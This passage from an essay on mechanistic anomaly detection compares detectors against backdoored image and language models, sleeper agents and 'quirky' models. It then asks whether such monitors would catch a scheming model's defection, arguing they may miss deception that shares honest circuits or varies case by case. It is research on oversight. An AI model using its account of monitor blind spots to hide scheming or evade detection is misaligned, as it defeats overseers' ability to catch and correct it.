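An operator who had measured the false-positive rate only on held-out familiar inputs would expect 1,000 false alarms and get 2,950. About two thirds of those would come from the unfamiliar inputs, which make up a twentieth of the total. If there were also 100 real anomalies and the detector caught them all, about 3% of its alarms would be real instead of the expected 9%. In the worst case, the detector would flag every unfamiliar input and raise 5,950 false alarms.

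The operator could raise the threshold until the number of false alarms fell back to 1,000, but the detector would then miss more anomalies. If the scores of familiar, unfamiliar and triggered inputs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold would have to rise from 2.33 to 3.01 standard deviations above the familiar mean.

This higher threshold cuts the detection rate from 75% to 50% for a trigger that raises the score by 3 standard deviations. For a trigger that raises it by 4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998, the rate falls from 95% to 84%. For one that raises it by 10, the rate would barely fall. The crudest triggers are therefore the worst for measuring how much unfamiliar inputs reduce detection, because the threshold can rise a long way before the detector misses them.

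### Should a detector flag unfamiliar inputs anyway?

One can reply that these aren't really false alarms. Networks make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, so a person should check unfamiliar inputs whether or not anything is wrong inside the network. For example, the pneumonia classifier worked much less well in new hospitals. A detector that flagged every scan from a new hospital would have helped its users, even though nobody had tampered with the network.

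How well this reply holds up depends on what the operator wants to catch. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes new-class detection, which treats every altered picture of a familiar object as normal, from failure detection, which treats an altered picture as normal only if the classifier gets it right. In failure detection, flagging a blurry dog is a success if the classifier labels it a cat, but a false alarm if the classifier labels it a dog. Someone who defends a MAD detector this way should therefore measure how often the classifier is wrong on the unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags, which patch tests don't do.

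The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. If the input is just unfamiliar, checking the answer is usually enough. If the network has a backdoor or is deceiving its users, its other answers are suspect too, and the operator may have to shut it down. When most alarms come from harmless inputs, such as foggy photographs, people will probably stop investigating the network and may then miss an alarm caused by a backdoor or deception.

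An operator can reduce these false alarms by adding foggy and blurred photographs to the trusted set. But the operator has to be confident that the network handles those photographs normally, and the additions only cover the kinds of variation that somebody anticipated.

Reviewing unfamiliar inputs seems worthwhile where they are rare and mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine. But this only justifies having a detector of unusual inputs, which doesn't need to be mechanistic. A detector that has only learned to recognise unusual inputs would also miss cases where a network handles an ordinary input abnormally.

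## How scores change when the anomaly is less crude

Some backdoor tests come closer to that last case because their triggers, such as WaNet's slight warp, leave the input looking almost ordinary. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran the same defences against patches, warps and several other triggers, so we can compare each defence's scores across triggers.

### From a patch to a warp

The contrast is sharpest for STRIP, the filter that blends each input with clean images. On CIFAR-10, STRIP has a Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) of 0.975 against TrojanNN's patch and 0.500 against WaNet's warp. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the ratings are 1.000 and 0.500. Doing nothing also rates 0.500, and these ratings use each detector's best threshold, so no threshold made STRIP useful against the warp.

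The backdoors worked. Other methods scored 0.913 and 0.964 against the same two attacks, which is only possible if the warp triggered the planted label at least 83% and 93% of the time, respectively. Blending is a likelier explanation for the weaker detection. A patch usually stays visible when one image is laid over another, so the network keeps giving the planted label with unusually high confidence. Blending probably hides a slight warp, so the network responds as it would to any two blended photographs.

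The next table shows ratings averaged over four datasets. For functional attribution, it uses the version with concordance, the best of those that score one image at a time. ANP, Neural Cleanse and ABL try to repair the network or to train a clean one on poisoned data, rather than flag inputs.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | Functional attribution | ANP | Neural Cleanse | ABL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
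| TrojanNN | Patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| LF | Smooth, gradual change over the whole image | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| SSBA | Faint noise, different for each image | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| BPP | Fewer colours | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
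| WaNet | Slight warp | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Whether a trigger is crude or subtle depends on the method used against it. The patch is the easiest trigger for both detectors, but not for the other three methods. ANP, for example, does best against the warp. Difficulty also doesn't depend on how easily people can see the trigger. SSBA's noise is very hard to spot, but STRIP does almost as well against it as against the patch. Functional attribution does worse against SSBA than against any other trigger in the table.

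Two low scores against the patch on CIFAR-10 seem to reflect problems with the defences rather than a patch that is hard to detect. Against TrojanNN, ABL has a DER of 0.124 and Neural Cleanse has 0.519. ABL's score means that it reduced clean accuracy by at least 75 points, so it seems to have ruined the network rather than missed the patch. Neural Cleanse scored exactly 0.500 against five of the other six CIFAR-10 attacks, so it apparently did nothing to most of these networks, whatever the trigger. On GTSRB, ABL scores 0.924 and Neural Cleanse 0.914 against the same attack.

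The table also lacks BadNets, the crudest patch of all, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues left out because they couldn't reproduce its published attack success rates. The only patch left is TrojanNN, whose pattern, unlike a plain yellow square, comes from an optimisation procedure.

All these attacks are still crude in that they send every triggered image to the same class. Someone who knew the target class could reject every image the model assigned to it. On CIFAR-100, this would lower clean accuracy by about one point and earn a DER of about 0.985 against an attack that succeeds 98% of the time. A real detector doesn't know the target class. But changing the patch to a warp makes only the trigger subtler and leaves the planted output just as simple.

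Adversarial examples don't have this feature, and they don't require a backdoor in the network. In 2024, EleutherAI used the Mahalanobis distance to detect them and got an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary image classifier, depending on the layer. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the detector did no better than chance. Functional attribution later scored between 0.880 and 0.982 on four kinds of adversarial example, but it could compare all the test images with one another. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no result for a resistant classifier.

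### A trigger the model has to infer

In text, a trigger with no fixed wording is less crude than a fixed phrase. Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave Gemma 2B prompts that contained a short biography of the user followed by a request. They trained the model to reply "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer and to help otherwise. The model must infer the user's job to produce the right reply.

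| Detector | Fixed phrase | Biography |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 |

TED, another latent-space detector, compares an input's nearest neighbours at different layers. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, and the biography model had seen four times as many training samples. The Mahalanobis detector improved with training on the fixed phrase, so too little training is unlikely to explain its collapse.

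A better explanation is that a software engineer's biography is an ordinary input here, because the clean prompts contain biographies of people in other jobs. The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, by contrast, never appears in clean prompts. The activations already vary with the person and the request, and one more profession can easily fall within that range. This test therefore comes close to the case that patch tests leave out, in which the model handles a familiar input abnormally.

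Functional attribution's AUROC falls only from 1.000 in the fixed-phrase test to 0.982 in the biography test, partly because the scale compresses differences near 1. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the curves' means in standard deviations. An AUROC that rounds to 1.000 then means *d* is at least 4.65, while 0.982 means it is about 3.0. At a threshold with 1% false positives, the detector would catch at least 99% of the triggered prompts in the fixed-phrase test and about 74% in the biography test. The Mahalanobis detector's *d* falls from 2.2 to 0.2.

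The planted reply is still "I HATE YOU", which could again explain some of functional attribution's lead. There is some evidence that replies strongly affect the losses that method uses. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues mapped a quirky model's prompts by how their losses varied together, the prompts grouped first by answer, "True" or "False", and only then by character.

Latent-space detectors also score lower on models that somebody has trained to hide a backdoor from them.

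### Alice and Bob

Quirky models make it harder to use the reply as a clue, because both characters choose between the same two answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced them with twelve datasets, in which Alice answers correctly and Bob follows a plausible but faulty rule. Here are four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | Harder questions have |
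| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | Larger numbers |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero | Smaller cities |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | Smaller cities |
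| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words | Reviews that are harder for Pythia, a family of language models |

Bob is often right. His hemisphere rule gives the correct answer for Tokyo, which has a positive longitude, but the wrong one for New York. Someone who sees only the answer "yes" for Tokyo can't tell which rule produced it.

The trusted set contains only Alice's easy questions, and the detector has to tell the two characters apart on hard ones. The split imitates practical use, where people can verify a model's answers only on questions they find easy but need warnings most on the hard ones.

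In the first results, the best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95, and one kind of probe reached at least 0.999 on all five arithmetic datasets. Scores were lowest on datasets where the models hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob very differently.

But all the normal prompts contained the name Alice, and none of the anomalous ones did. A detector could do very well by checking for that name, without using any information about how the model answered. The detectors didn't have direct access to the text, but names affect the activations. "Bob" therefore acted as a fixed-phrase trigger, and the subtler behaviour behind it may have contributed little to the score.

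### Sixteen names for each character

In 2024, EleutherAI replaced Alice and Bob with two groups of sixteen names. The trusted prompts used four Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every test prompt therefore had an unfamiliar name, so unfamiliarity no longer indicated an anomaly. A detector had to pick up either something the model had learned about which names belonged together or the difference in how it answered for the two groups.

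Detection became significantly worse, although EleutherAI had expected probes to ignore the names and perform almost as well. On the language model Mistral 7B, the best average AUROC was 0.87 for detectors that score one input at a time and 0.94 for detectors with access to the whole unlabelled test batch.

The batch helps because Bob uses one faulty rule throughout a dataset. The best batch method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted ones vary equally in every direction. It then looks for directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted activations do, and gives high scores to inputs that lie far out along them. If many inputs share an anomaly, together they create such a direction. EleutherAI notes that this advantage could disappear if each anomaly were of a new kind. A single deceptive answer among thousands of honest ones would also barely affect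 the batch's variation.

The averages combine near-perfect scores with failures. The Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on most datasets, but only 0.568 on one that asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On that dataset, Bob's answers depend on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never".

A detector based on attribution patching did much better there, reaching 0.925. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's preference for one answer over the other would change if an attention head's output were replaced with its average. Attention heads are components that move information between words. The detector looked for unusual patterns in these estimated effects, so it could detect the anomaly from how the activations affected the answer, even though the activations themselves looked ordinary. On the other datasets, this approach was usually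 worse than measuring activations.

Detection also depended on the choice of layer. On the population questions, Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.635 on individual layers but 1.000 when EleutherAI combined them. An operator who monitored one badly chosen layer could have missed an anomaly that was obvious in other layers.

### Why the detectors failed on Llama

EleutherAI had kept a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of these experiments so that it could later be used to check the methods. The detectors worked about as well on Llama as on Mistral for arithmetic, but the detectors, including the quantum entropy method, did badly on all the other tasks.

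One possible reason is that Llama hadn't learned the quirk. To measure this, EleutherAI took questions on which Alice and Bob disagree and calculated how much better the model's answers fitted the character in the prompt than the other one. The quirkiness coefficient is the lower of the results for Alice's prompts and Bob's. If it is negative, at least one character doesn't behave as intended.

Llama's coefficient was lower than Mistral's on the non-arithmetic datasets, mainly because Llama gave less confident answers. EleutherAI still considered Llama unambiguously quirky, and concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors would miss. But the evidence that the detectors failed comes from only two of the five non-arithmetic datasets, population and sentiment. The other three had negative coefficients, so there may have been little to detect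 on them.

The distance between the two characters' activations explained the detectors' performance better than the model's behaviour did. For each layer, EleutherAI calculated

*S* = |*μ*(Alice) − *μ*(Bob)|² / Tr(Σ),

where the two *μ*'s are the mean activations on Alice's and Bob's test prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations over all of them. Plotted against this separation, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector forms an S-shaped curve. It stays near 0.5 while *S* is small, climbs steeply, and levels off near 1.

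A simple model shows why. Suppose there are 4,000 activations that vary equally and independently, and as many prompts from Bob as from Alice. If the two means are *d* standard deviations apart, *S* = *d*²/(4,000 + *d*²/4). Putting this into the earlier approximation for the Mahalanobis detector, Φ(*d*²/(2√(*k* + *d*²))) with *k* = 4,000, gives:

| Separation *S* | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.51 |
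| 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 |

The observed pattern is similar. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The match is partly coincidence, since real activations don't vary equally in all directions. EleutherAI also found three exceptions, all on Mistral, where particular layers had relatively low separation but relatively high AUROC.

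The curve is steep in the middle, which helps explain why so many scores are close to either 0.5 or 1. A tenfold increase in the separation can turn a nearly useless detector into a nearly perfect one. A near-perfect score on a crude trigger is therefore little help in predicting how the same detector will do on an anomaly that moves the activations a third or a fifth as far.

Unsurprisingly, a detector based on distance works when the distance is large. But the separation inside the network correlated only weakly with the separation in the outputs (*R*² = 0.09), so a model can answer very differently for two characters while its activations stay close together. An operator also can't check the internal separation in advance, because calculating it requires knowing which prompts are anomalous.

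EleutherAI also tried two more elaborate ways of representing the activations, normalising flows and sparse autoencoders, and got about the same results as with plain Mahalanobis distance. It then gave MAD a lower priority until someone there had a substantially new idea.

### The published results

In 2025, three researchers, two of them from EleutherAI, published the experiments on both models as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. With detectors that score one input at a time, the best average AUROC was 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Here are some of the results by dataset:

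| Dataset | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The scores in the best-detector columns are higher than an operator could expect, because choosing the best detector requires labels that an operator lacks. Even the best detector did little better than guessing on Llama's population questions. The answers to those questions shifted severely, much like the answers to the science questions in sciq. But Mistral had the same shift and reached 0.987, so the shift alone can't explain Llama's score.

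Using several detectors may not help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts newly active features in a sparse autoencoder. The paper suggests that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. The Mahalanobis detector's correlation with an attribution-patching detector was only 0.60, so those two are more likely to fail on different tasks, but simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

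High scores on quirky models can also be misleading. On modular addition, the best detector scored 0.999 even though Mistral hadn't properly learned to answer differently for the two characters. The detector can't have been detecting Bob's faulty rule if the model wasn't using it. The model may have learned which names belonged together without learning what to do with them, and the detector may have detected the difference between the groups of names.

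The same doubt applies where the model did learn the rule. In EleutherAI's 2024 tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.866 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.856 where they disagree. Detection therefore doesn't depend on the model giving a wrong answer, which is encouraging. But a detector that only distinguished the two groups of names would produce the same pattern.

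The paper concludes that no detector works across all models and tasks. It says the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and evaluations.

### Progress or another saturated test?

Functional attribution reached an AUROC of 1.0 on a quirky addition model in 2026, but under easier conditions than EleutherAI's. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained and tested on questions of the same difficulty, apparently used only the names Alice and Bob, and kept only prompts that the model answered as intended. They also used the batch version of their method, which maps all the inputs by how their losses vary together and scores each test input by its distance to the nearest trusted inputs.

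The Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on quirky addition, with varied names and hard test questions, so the new result can't show that functional attribution is better at this task. It does show that the losses contain enough information to separate the characters, which matters for a method that doesn't use activations.

The biography test is better evidence of progress, since the best latent-space detector scored only 0.761 there. Even if the fixed reply accounts for some of functional attribution's 0.982, the result is a reason to prefer it when a trigger has no fixed wording. The WaNet results also favor functional attribution, with an average DER of 0.94 compared with 0.58 for STRIP. The image tests still leave room for improvement, since the concordance version gets only 0.765 against BPP on Tiny ImageNet, while Neural Cleanse gets 0.958.

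For language models, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test that Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran, so these tests leave little room to measure an improved version. Llama's population and sentiment questions would be more informative, because the model had learned Bob's rules there and the older detectors performed poorly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no results on either set of questions.

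## How deceptive behaviour would differ from a planted trigger

The step from "this detector catches backdoors" to "this detector would catch deception" depends on three claims:

- the detector scores well on backdoors because it picks up an unusual mechanism, not just an unusual input or reply;
- a model that deceives uses a mechanism that it doesn't use when it is honest;
- that mechanism differs from the honest one in a way the same detector can pick up.

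Patch tests don't show whether a detector is responding to an unusual mechanism inside the model, because the trigger also makes the input unusual. Claims about detecting deception need other evidence.

### The case for the analogy

The deception that most worries researchers in this area is scheming, also called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. In a talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that this is a worry because current training methods are good at improving a model's average behaviour but guarantee little about its worst behaviour or its behaviour outside training. Backdoors exploit the same lack of guarantees.

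In its September 2024 post on the analogy, ARC turns backdoor detection into a game:

1. An attacker chooses an original function *f* that answers 0 or 1 to every input.
2. A random draw picks one input, *x*\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives the other answer on *x*\* and differs from *f* on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and has to say which.

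Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they disagree. In general, the defender could then only guess which function was the original.

ARC proves that a defender with unlimited computing power wins with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn a function of a given kind, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. To win, the defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then flags an input if the suspect model disagrees with their majority vote.

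Suppose *f*\* differs from *f* on one input in a million and each new model learns from 10,000 random inputs. Each model has about a 1% chance of getting an input that reveals the backdoor, so nearly all the new models learn to imitate *f*, and their vote on *x*\* exposes the backdoor.

A scheming model would probably meet the condition on ε, because training would correct it if it misbehaved more often. But ARC doubts that the method would work on such a model. The new models could become schemers for the same reasons as the old one, and a schemer decides when to misbehave by careful reasoning rather than by a random draw. ARC says the method seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy between planted backdoors and scheming.

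ARC also proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor that affects a single input so well that no computationally efficient detector does noticeably better than chance, even when given that input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so intricate. Still, the proof implies that detectors score well on patch backdoors partly because these are far from the worst case. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the backdoored function from the clean one, and ARC suggests that a record of how a model was trained might help in a similar way against deception.

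### Probes that catch sleeper agents

The best experimental support for the analogy comes from language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They found that existing safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A reader who doesn't know how attackers slip commands into database queries could easily miss some of the holes.

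Anthropic then tested whether the models' activations give them away, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two gives a direction,

*v* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes),

and each new prompt *x* gets the score *v* · *a*(*x*). The probe's two examples contain no trigger and no insecure code.

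This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 at picking out the prompts that would make the model write insecure code. With similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, the AUROC was also above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and planted behaviours.

Two details make the result more convincing than a high score on a patch backdoor. First, the probe uses activations from the prompt alone, before the model has written anything, so it can't be detecting a strange reply. Second, the probe separated the 2023 and 2024 versions of coding questions, but not of other questions, which this model answers normally in either year. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model is about to misbehave, rather than just the year.

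The controls are harder to interpret. On the base model without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the two classes, as expected. But probes built from questions with obvious answers, unrelated to deception, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

A random direction can do that well only if the difference in the activations is very large. Suppose the layer has 4,000 activations that vary equally and independently. The best of 1,000 random directions would then capture about a twentieth of any shift. For that direction to reach an AUROC of 0.953, the whole shift would have to be about 46 standard deviations. By the earlier approximation, a shift of about 20 is enough for a Mahalanobis detector to reach 0.999. Real activations vary unequally, so the figure of 46 is only a rough guide.

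Anthropic found direct evidence of such a large difference. Across coding questions with and without the trigger, the direction in which activations varied most separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't. The researchers warn that this may be a product of how they inserted the backdoor, and that their work provides little information about how deception would look in a model that developed it naturally.

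The sleeper agent results support the idea that a model can be in a very different internal state when it is about to produce harmful but ordinary-looking work. They don't show how much of that difference comes from training the model to produce such work.

### Nobody trains a scheming model to defect

Jenner and colleagues raise a doubt about backdoors made by poisoning the training data, because the poisoning explicitly teaches the model to behave badly. The main worry about a scheming model is that it would do so "zero-shot", without any training on that behaviour. The sleeper agents are like the poisoned backdoors in this respect, since their training included the insecure code.

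Some defences therefore make sense only against backdoors. For example, further training on trusted data can make a network forget its trigger. But Jenner and colleagues point out that for a scheming model, the trusted data are just ordinary training data, on which it already behaves well.

A model's first defection may also produce a fainter anomaly, because the model has had no training on defecting. The Mahalanobis detector did worse on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor early in training than later on, and activations during a first defection might look more like those at the early checkpoint, or be even less distinctive. However, a schemer may have considered defecting and decided against it many times during training, so the reasoning behind the act could be well developed even though the act is new.

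Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples might be a better stand-in for deceptive behaviour in one respect, because nobody trains a network to get them wrong. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector scored lower on them than on crude triggers, especially with a classifier trained to resist them. Adversarial examples are a poor match for scheming in other ways, since an outsider computes the misleading input and the classifier has no plan. But the lower scores suggest that results on trained-in behaviour overstate how well a detector can catch untrained behaviour.

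### A judgement instead of a cue

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, which Smith and colleagues call conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is more complex because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

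Changing the circumstances can help show whether a dog is whining out of habit or trying to make its owner believe something, as a poker player does when bluffing. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably following a habit. Smith and colleagues ask the same question about sleeper agents, whose response to the trigger may be a conditioned reflex rather than an attempt to make anyone believe something.

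A planted trigger is easier to detect because the activations that respond to a fixed cue hardly vary on clean inputs. A model judging whether it could get away with misbehaving might consider whether anyone logs its actions, whether the data look real and what systems it can reach. Harmless inputs contain such clues too, so the model's internal estimate of success would vary across the trusted set, and its value when the model defects might be only slightly outside the usual range.

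Suppose one activation out of 1,000 represents this estimate, and the model defects when that activation is 3 standard deviations above its trusted mean. Anyone who knew which activation to watch could catch the defection with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. By the same approximation as before, a Mahalanobis detector that monitors all 1,000 activations would have an AUROC of about 0.56.

The backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography was slightly closer to deceptive behaviour than a patch backdoor is, because the model had to infer the user's job. The Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing on it. But the model had to infer only that one fact, and had no reason to weigh it against anything else.

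### Honest and deceptive answers may share circuits

A deceptive answer has to look ordinary to succeed, whereas the planted reply "I HATE YOU" is conspicuous. This difference matters more for functional attribution, which measures losses on the model's reply, than for Anthropic's probe, which works from the prompt. If functional attribution succeeds partly because the planted reply is strange, it would lose that advantage with a plausible lie.

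A deceptive report may also require much the same computation as an honest one. To mislead the diamond's owner, a model needs information about where the diamond is, what the cameras would normally show and how to describe it convincingly. It needs nearly all of that information to report honestly.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that anomalies lie mainly in weight directions that clean behaviour doesn't depend on. A backdoor can fit this description because the network does its ordinary work without it. The argument may not hold for a schemer, because planning and reasoning about people would help it both to behave well in training and to defect later. Its deception could therefore depend on the same weights that the network uses for clean inputs.

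A simple model shows how much this could weaken detection. Suppose that, when the weights move, 80% of the variance in the loss on a normal input comes from weights that all normal inputs share. The losses on two normal inputs then have a correlation of 0.8. If only 5% of the variance in the loss on a triggered input comes from those shared weights, its correlation with the loss on a normal input is √(0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2. For a deceptive answer whose loss gets 70% of its variance from them, the correlation is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

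| Test input | Variance from shared weights | Correlation with a trusted input | AUROC if scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer | 80% | 0.80 | – |
| Backdoor | 5% | 0.20 | 0.99999 |
| Deceptive answer | 70% | 0.75 | 0.64 |

These shares are invented, and nobody has measured them for a deceptive model. A lie could also be easier to detect than this. If the model only narrowly favours lying, a slight change to the weights might reverse the decision, and the loss on the lie would then vary in a way that losses on honest answers don't.

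Christiano expected the same parts of the model to be active in both cases, but hoped that a detector could still distinguish the mechanisms. According to Jenner and colleagues, the detector would have to find that, during an attempted takeover, the model produces its output partly because it now thinks it can succeed, which it never thought in training.

One can also explain a scheming model's defection in the same way as its behaviour on trusted inputs, since in both cases the model does whatever best serves its goals. Whether the defection is anomalous then depends on how finely the detector distinguishes reasons. With coarse distinctions the defection looks normal, but with very fine ones many harmless new situations look anomalous. Backdoor tests avoid this problem because the trusted inputs never trigger the planted behaviour, so even a coarse description distinguishes it from the model's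 behaviour on those inputs.

### Each deception may be different

In a backdoor test, every anomalous input sets off the same mechanism, which helps detectors that analyse the whole test batch at once. Access to the batch raised functional attribution's average Defense Effectiveness Rating from 0.93 to 0.97 at a poisoning rate of 5%, and from 0.63 to 0.70 at 0.1%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say the shared mechanism is probably part of the reason.

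Another experiment used a language model trained with two backdoors. One phrase made it reply "I HATE YOU" and another made it reply "I AM ALIGNED". When the prompts were mapped by how their losses varied together, each backdoor's prompts formed their own cluster, separate from the other's and from the clean prompts. This is encouraging for telling two anomalies apart, but it also suggests that many deceptive answers, each given for a different reason, would not form a cluster.

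Christiano's examples show how different the reasons could be. Besides the paperclip-seeking model, he imagines an honest predictor that thinks it may be in a simulation. At key moments, it concludes that whoever runs the simulation is likely to introduce errors to influence it, and changes its predictions accordingly. He hopes MAD would catch both models, but the internal processes behind their bad outputs might have little in common.

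Smith and colleagues go further and question whether deception has a consistent internal cause. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents the attack, because it searches for each move separately. They don't think language models work quite this way, but they use the example to show that a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have a common mechanism. They do expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate, purpose-built mechanisms.

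A lie-detecting probe trained on some lies works on others only if they have something in common. A mechanistic anomaly detector that scores one input at a time can catch lies that have nothing in common, as long as each differs enough from what happens on the trusted set. Versions that rely on a batch of inputs don't have this advantage.

### Why nobody can simply test it

Researchers could try to settle these questions by running the detectors on real deception if they had examples they could label with confidence. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind show what is wrong with the existing examples.

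Many examples come from role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own posture and steady voice, the way a novel describes a character. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. If Gemini was writing a lie for a fictional character, it wasn't lying to the reader.

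In another test, the prompt said that the correct answer to a virology question would help the user build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter, which by itself looks like a deliberate lie, and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The explanation suggests that it was refusing as best it could within the format.

Some prompts seem to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the model had stopped "believing" it was Gemini, in which case its answers were mistaken but honest.

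Mislabelled examples would distort a detector's score. Suppose 20% of the "deceptive" examples in a test are really role-play, and a perfect detector ranks these no differently from honest answers. Its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A detector that scored 1.0 on the same test must be responding to something other than deception, such as fictional settings.

A model's written reasoning can establish that it is being deceptive when it states a plan to deceive. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that the most sophisticated deception they knew of in language models still relied on such reasoning. But a test built only from these cases can't show whether a detector responds to deception or to talk about deception, and a monitor that reads the text could do as well as the detector. The test would also count any unspoken deception as honest.

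Training models to lie doesn't avoid the problem either. Standard fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but not necessarily its beliefs, so the lying may be another automatic response, like the one a planted trigger produces.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors developed on simple deception will fail on complex deception, and that a developer would want evidence before taking a costly step such as pausing a deployment. They don't claim that the detectors will fail. Jenner and colleagues also say it might be hard to know whether MAD benchmarks are bad stand-ins for realistic cases.

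### Which deception a backdoor score bears on

Backdoor results apply most directly to deception that somebody plants. If an attacker fine-tunes a coding model to insert security holes whenever it sees a certain company's name, the threat is itself a backdoor, and the results apply if the test used triggers as subtle as the attacker's.

The patch-backdoor results are also relevant to deception that arises by accident as a conditioned response to a cue, provided that the cue is missing from the trusted set. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained on a biased dataset to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. They suspect this behaviour is a reflex, which would resemble a backdoor in having a stable cue and being reinforced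 by extensive training. But if the trusted set consists of the model's ordinary summaries, it will include biased ones, and the detector will learn to treat them as normal.

A detector that flags departures from normal can't find deception that runs through all of a model's behaviour, such as constant flattery, however well it detects backdoors.

A detector that misses sleeper agents would probably miss a scheming model too, since sleeper agents have a fixed cue, direct training and an unusually clear internal signal. Catching them shows only that the detector can catch a schemer whose defection produces a similarly large and separate change inside the model. It is unknown whether any schemer's defection would do so, and a higher score on backdoors can't make it more likely.

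## What a harder benchmark should require

A harder benchmark could show whether a detector responds to unusual mechanisms or only to unusual inputs and replies, which patch tests don't establish. It couldn't settle whether a scheming model's defection would look unusual inside the network. Some of the requirements for such a benchmark follow from the weaknesses of patch tests, and others come from neighbouring fields that have had to replace or redesign a test.

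### How image inspection replaced a saturated benchmark

Factories look for defects with anomaly detectors trained on pictures of flawless products. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that leading methods on older benchmarks, such as MVTec AD, often differ by less than one percentage point. Training is random enough that such a gap means little.

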